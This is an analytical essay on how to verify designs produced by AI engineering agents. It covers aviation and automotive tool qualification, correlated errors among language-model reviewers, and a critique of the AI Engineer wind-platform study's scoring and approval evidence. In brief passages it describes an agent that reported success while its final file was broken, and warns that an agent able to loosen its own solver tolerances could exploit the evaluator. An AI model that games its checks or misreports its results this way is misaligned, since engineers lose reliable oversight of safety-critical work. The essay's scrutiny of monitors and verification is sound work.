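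*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) says that whoever produces a piece of work should not approve it, and ranks five ways of verifying code. Tests with a definite right answer come first, a language model acting as judge comes fourth, and human approval comes last, as "supervision, not a check". This order is reasonable for faults that a test can expose, but poor for a missing load, because there may be no fixed rule to detect it.

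### When a tool needs more evidence

A firm that relies on a program to check designs needs evidence that it can trust the program. The aviation and car industries have rules for deciding how much evidence is enough. These rules cover software and electronics, so they don't apply directly to a program that sizes a bracket, but their reasoning carries over.

In aviation, tool qualification means showing that a software tool is dependable enough for a particular use. The standard is DO-330, which the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) recognises. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, a paper from a user group for the standard, explains that a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* adds that other tools may do some of the verifying.

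LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists five levels of tool qualification, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Software level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

| Kind of tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could put an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checking tool whose results also justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
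| Checking tool that could only miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Checking tools face lighter requirements because they cannot create a flaw and other checks normally remain. The middle row covers firms that use a tool's results to justify dropping some of those other checks. By the same logic, a firm that stops breaking sample brackets to test them, because they pass its software's checks, should hold the software to a stricter standard than before.

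Car makers follow ISO 26262, which classifies each tool by whether a malfunction could lead to a breach of a safety requirement and by how confident engineers are that they would prevent or detect the resulting error. Most tools could cause such a breach, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification*. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* describes three grades of confidence: high, medium and everything else. Tools whose errors engineers would almost certainly catch fall into the lowest class, TCL1, and need no qualification, unlike tools in TCL2 and TCL3, whose errors could more easily go unnoticed.

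A tool's class depends on how a project uses it. If a manager cancels a test planned for the end of the process, every tool that relied on that test to expose its errors may need more evidence, even though its code hasn't changed.

### Asking a second language model

A firm whose AI agent produces designs might ask another company's language model to review them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different language models make the same mistake. They used two public rankings based on multiple-choice questions, Helm with 71 models and HuggingFace with 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on HuggingFace. Random choice among the wrong options would have given 33% and 13%.

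When models made mistakes, those from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often in their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A firm that replaces its reviewing model with a more accurate one may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

Suppose a reviewing model gets 20% of four-option questions wrong. If its errors were unrelated to the designing model's, it would endorse about 7% of that model's wrong answers (20% × 1/3). But if it errs on half of the questions the designing model got wrong, because they are hard for both, and picks the same wrong option 60% of the time, it endorses 30% of the wrong answers (50% × 60%).

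Kim and colleagues found this effect when one model marked the others' answers. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself because it made some of the same mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones because it could not recognise right answers to questions it would have got wrong. An old checker might therefore reject good work from a new design agent.

The study undermines the assumption that models from different suppliers give independent opinions. However, it tested exam questions rather than structural designs, and some wrong options are so tempting that two people would also agree on them. Tan sensibly concludes that engineers should treat agreement among models as a signal and test how well it predicts correctness on problems with known answers.

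### Checkers in the loop

*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (Cheng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find what has changed between two versions of a long specification. A missed change could leave a braking system designed to an old requirement. The method combines several models with simpler programs that do not share the models' weaknesses. Three of the four researchers work for the car-parts supplier DENSO.

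Customers' specifications are confidential, so the researchers demonstrated the method on two versions of a public automotive standard, each about 150 pages long. For every section of the new version, a model searched for the matching sections of the old one. The combined suggestions of three models included 79% of the matches that engineers had identified. A conventional program then compared word frequencies and filtered out suggestions that resembled the new section no more closely than randomly chosen sections did. The filter removed few correct suggestions, and 87% of those that remained were correct.

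The model must also quote the old and new wording for every change it reports. If it lists a requirement as new, a program searches the old text for a similar one.

All these checks test necessary conditions, so a correct answer should pass them, but a wrong one may pass too. Cheng and colleagues say that the checks do not eliminate errors. A filter also cannot restore the matches that all three models missed, which were about one in five. People still give the final safety sign-off.

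One failure shows why the last check should be on the delivered file. An agent was updating a design model. Its intermediate versions passed every check, and it reported success. But when it wrote the final file, it replaced a double colon with a full stop, and the file no longer worked. The researchers' software now keeps the last version that passed and returns to it if the final one fails.

### The AI Engineer

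Yu and colleagues went further with the floating wind platform, a steel hull that holds up a 20 MW turbine at sea. Their agent, The AI Engineer, works through a loop:

1. A language model turns the owner's wishes, the sea conditions and the rules into a specification.
2. Topology optimisation, starting from a published reference platform, finds where the steel should go.
3. The software enlarges the result. It keeps the heights fixed and first scales the widths by the square root of the power, so a platform for four times the power starts out twice as wide.
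4. Another search chooses the diameters and wall thicknesses that give the least weight, within limits on strength, fatigue, tilt and natural frequency.
5. A simulation of wind, waves, moorings and turbine controls tests the platform, and the software produces drawings and a report.
6. An Automated Reviewer scores the design, and the search ends if the score is high enough.

When something fails, the agent chooses a repair. It may improve the mesh, change the dimensions, go back to an earlier stage or loosen the solver's tolerance.

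The benchmark for the AI Engineer's platform is TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration project on which more than 200 people worked for two years. The AI Engineer's platform needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, compared with TuQiang's 278, a saving of 8.1% or 450 tonnes in all. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are among the paper's co-authors. They had good access to the figures, but no independent person or organisation made the comparison.

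### Whether the reviewer predicts regulators' judgement

The Automated Reviewer gives each design five scores out of 100 and combines them with fixed weights: steel use 30%, unit cost 25%, and capacity, ease of construction and fatigue life 15% each. A design needs a total of at least 85 and no score below 60. Yu and colleagues submitted their best design, which scored 91, to the China Classification Society (CCS), a body that checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. After CCS granted the design approval in principle, Yu and colleagues called the threshold "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment".

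The weights make this unlikely. Steel and cost make up 55% of the total score, and a body that checks safety has little reason to care about either. A design with the lowest permitted fatigue score and full marks for the rest would score 94, more than the submitted design. A heavy, expensive platform that scored 60 on both steel and cost and full marks on everything else would get 78 and fail, though a regulator might prefer it.

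Steel may even count twice. The new platform's reported cost, 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, is exactly TuQiang's 19,800 reduced in proportion to the steel, which suggests that the cost was estimated from the steel and adds no separate information.

Separate solvers check a platform's strength, fatigue and tilt before the Reviewer scores it. The Reviewer runs no simulations, so it is better understood as a way to rank designs that have already passed other checks than as a safeguard against weak ones.

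The threshold of 85 also cannot mark the line between approval and rejection. Yu and colleagues set it at the 90th percentile of reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those approved projects must have scored below it. A score of 85 marks an unusually economical design.

The statistical evidence comes from a reference fleet of 11 real floating wind projects. The researchers scored each project twice, once with the Reviewer and once against published classification rules, and compared the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.717, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. With 11 projects, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so the true agreement could be weak or excellent. The researchers had also used the same fleet to calibrate the Reviewer, and they applied the classification rules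 themselves rather than using regulators' verdicts.

They also report that the two scores agreed closely for 89% of projects. That is impossible with 11 projects, since nine of 11 is 82% and 10 of 11 is 91%, but it matches eight of nine. Without ties, a rank correlation of 0.717 is also possible with nine projects but not with 11. Two projects may be missing from the comparison.

### What one approval proves

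Suppose a share p of the designs that the Reviewer accepts would fail a regulator's examination. If n such designs are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n do pass, we can exclude, at 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made this less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Designs submitted, all approved | Failure rates excluded at 95% confidence |
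|---|---|
| 1 | above 95% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n, a rule that Tan traces to 1934 work on exact confidence limits. Yu and colleagues submitted one design, and its approval is compatible with a Reviewer whose choices would fail nine times in ten.

Even this overstates the evidence, because the design changed after the Reviewer chose it. CCS's experts raised three rounds of questions, first on the design's rationale and stability, then on its strength and fatigue life, and finally on its moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The researchers replied with further analyses and revised the design. The approval is therefore evidence about a platform that the agent, the researchers and the CCS experts all helped to shape.

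Nobody expects a team to submit 299 platforms, and a smaller experiment would be more informative if it included designs that the Reviewer had rejected. Outside experts could assess ten designs with scores from 60 to 95 without knowing the scores. If they approved the low-scoring designs as readily as the high-scoring ones, the scores would not predict the experts' judgement, even if the experts approved every high-scoring design.

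Neff recommends that AI systems earn trust as new engineers do, with people scrutinising their work closely at first and relaxing after "thousands of successful applications". That many successes would be about enough to show a failure rate near 0.1%, but makers of one-off platforms may never reach that number.

### What approval in principle leaves out

Approval in principle is an opinion on a concept. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* states that it does not guarantee regulatory approval or assure that a design can meet any code. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2023) says it confirms that a concept complies with the "intent" of the most applicable rules, subject to conditions that the client must meet before final approval.

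Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their software doesn't produce weld maps, inspection schedules or plans for lifting the hull in the yard, and they leave detailed design and construction to people. They also acknowledge that their simulation cannot fully resolve breaking waves slamming into the hull, so studying those impacts takes wave-basin tests or a great deal of computation. They say a full-scale prototype is needed to support any claim that the platform would survive a typhoon. The 8.1% saving is provisional because detailed design may add steel at joints that the concept design simplifies.

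The work that remains after approval in principle can take a long time. Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026) reports on a floating hull that the Chinese manufacturer Dongfang Electric designed for a 17 MW wind turbine. The China Classification Society (CCS) approved the design in principle in September 2024. The team then redesigned the hull several times and simulated fatigue at the most heavily loaded points. Xinhua did not report approval of the detailed design until August 2026, and the company had not yet built the hull.

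### What the submitting engineer would need to see

Yu and colleagues hold that the human engineer who submits a design remains ultimately accountable for it, and that the AI is a "computational collaborator" with no legal standing as an author. If a platform fails, the people on it therefore have someone to ask for an explanation. But it would be fair to blame the engineer only if she had the evidence, competence, time and authority to refuse the design.

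A score of 91 would not give her that evidence, and the complete record of the search is too long for one person to read. She needs someone to extract the parts her decision depends on.

She would want the list of load cases and the origin of each, because a language model derived the list from a written request. She would also want to know each time the agent loosened a tolerance, and what the result was at the original setting. An agent that can relax the test its own design must pass could easily exploit the evaluator, even if nobody intended it. Because the design changed during the CCS review, she would want the strength, stability and fatigue checks repeated on the final version.

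She also needs evidence from outside the loop. The paper's main results come from single runs of the solvers, and it recommends repeating the whole process because the language model's decisions can vary. Repetition would expose that variation but not an error that every run shares. To find such an error, another team would have to draw up its own loads, analyse the hull with a different program, and then test a scale model in a wave basin.

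The AI Engineer has an optional setting that lets an expert inspect the work between phases, change priorities or freeze part of the design. An engineer who will be responsible for the platform has good reason to make the first inspection compulsory, because at that point she has only a specification to read and can add a missing load in a few minutes.
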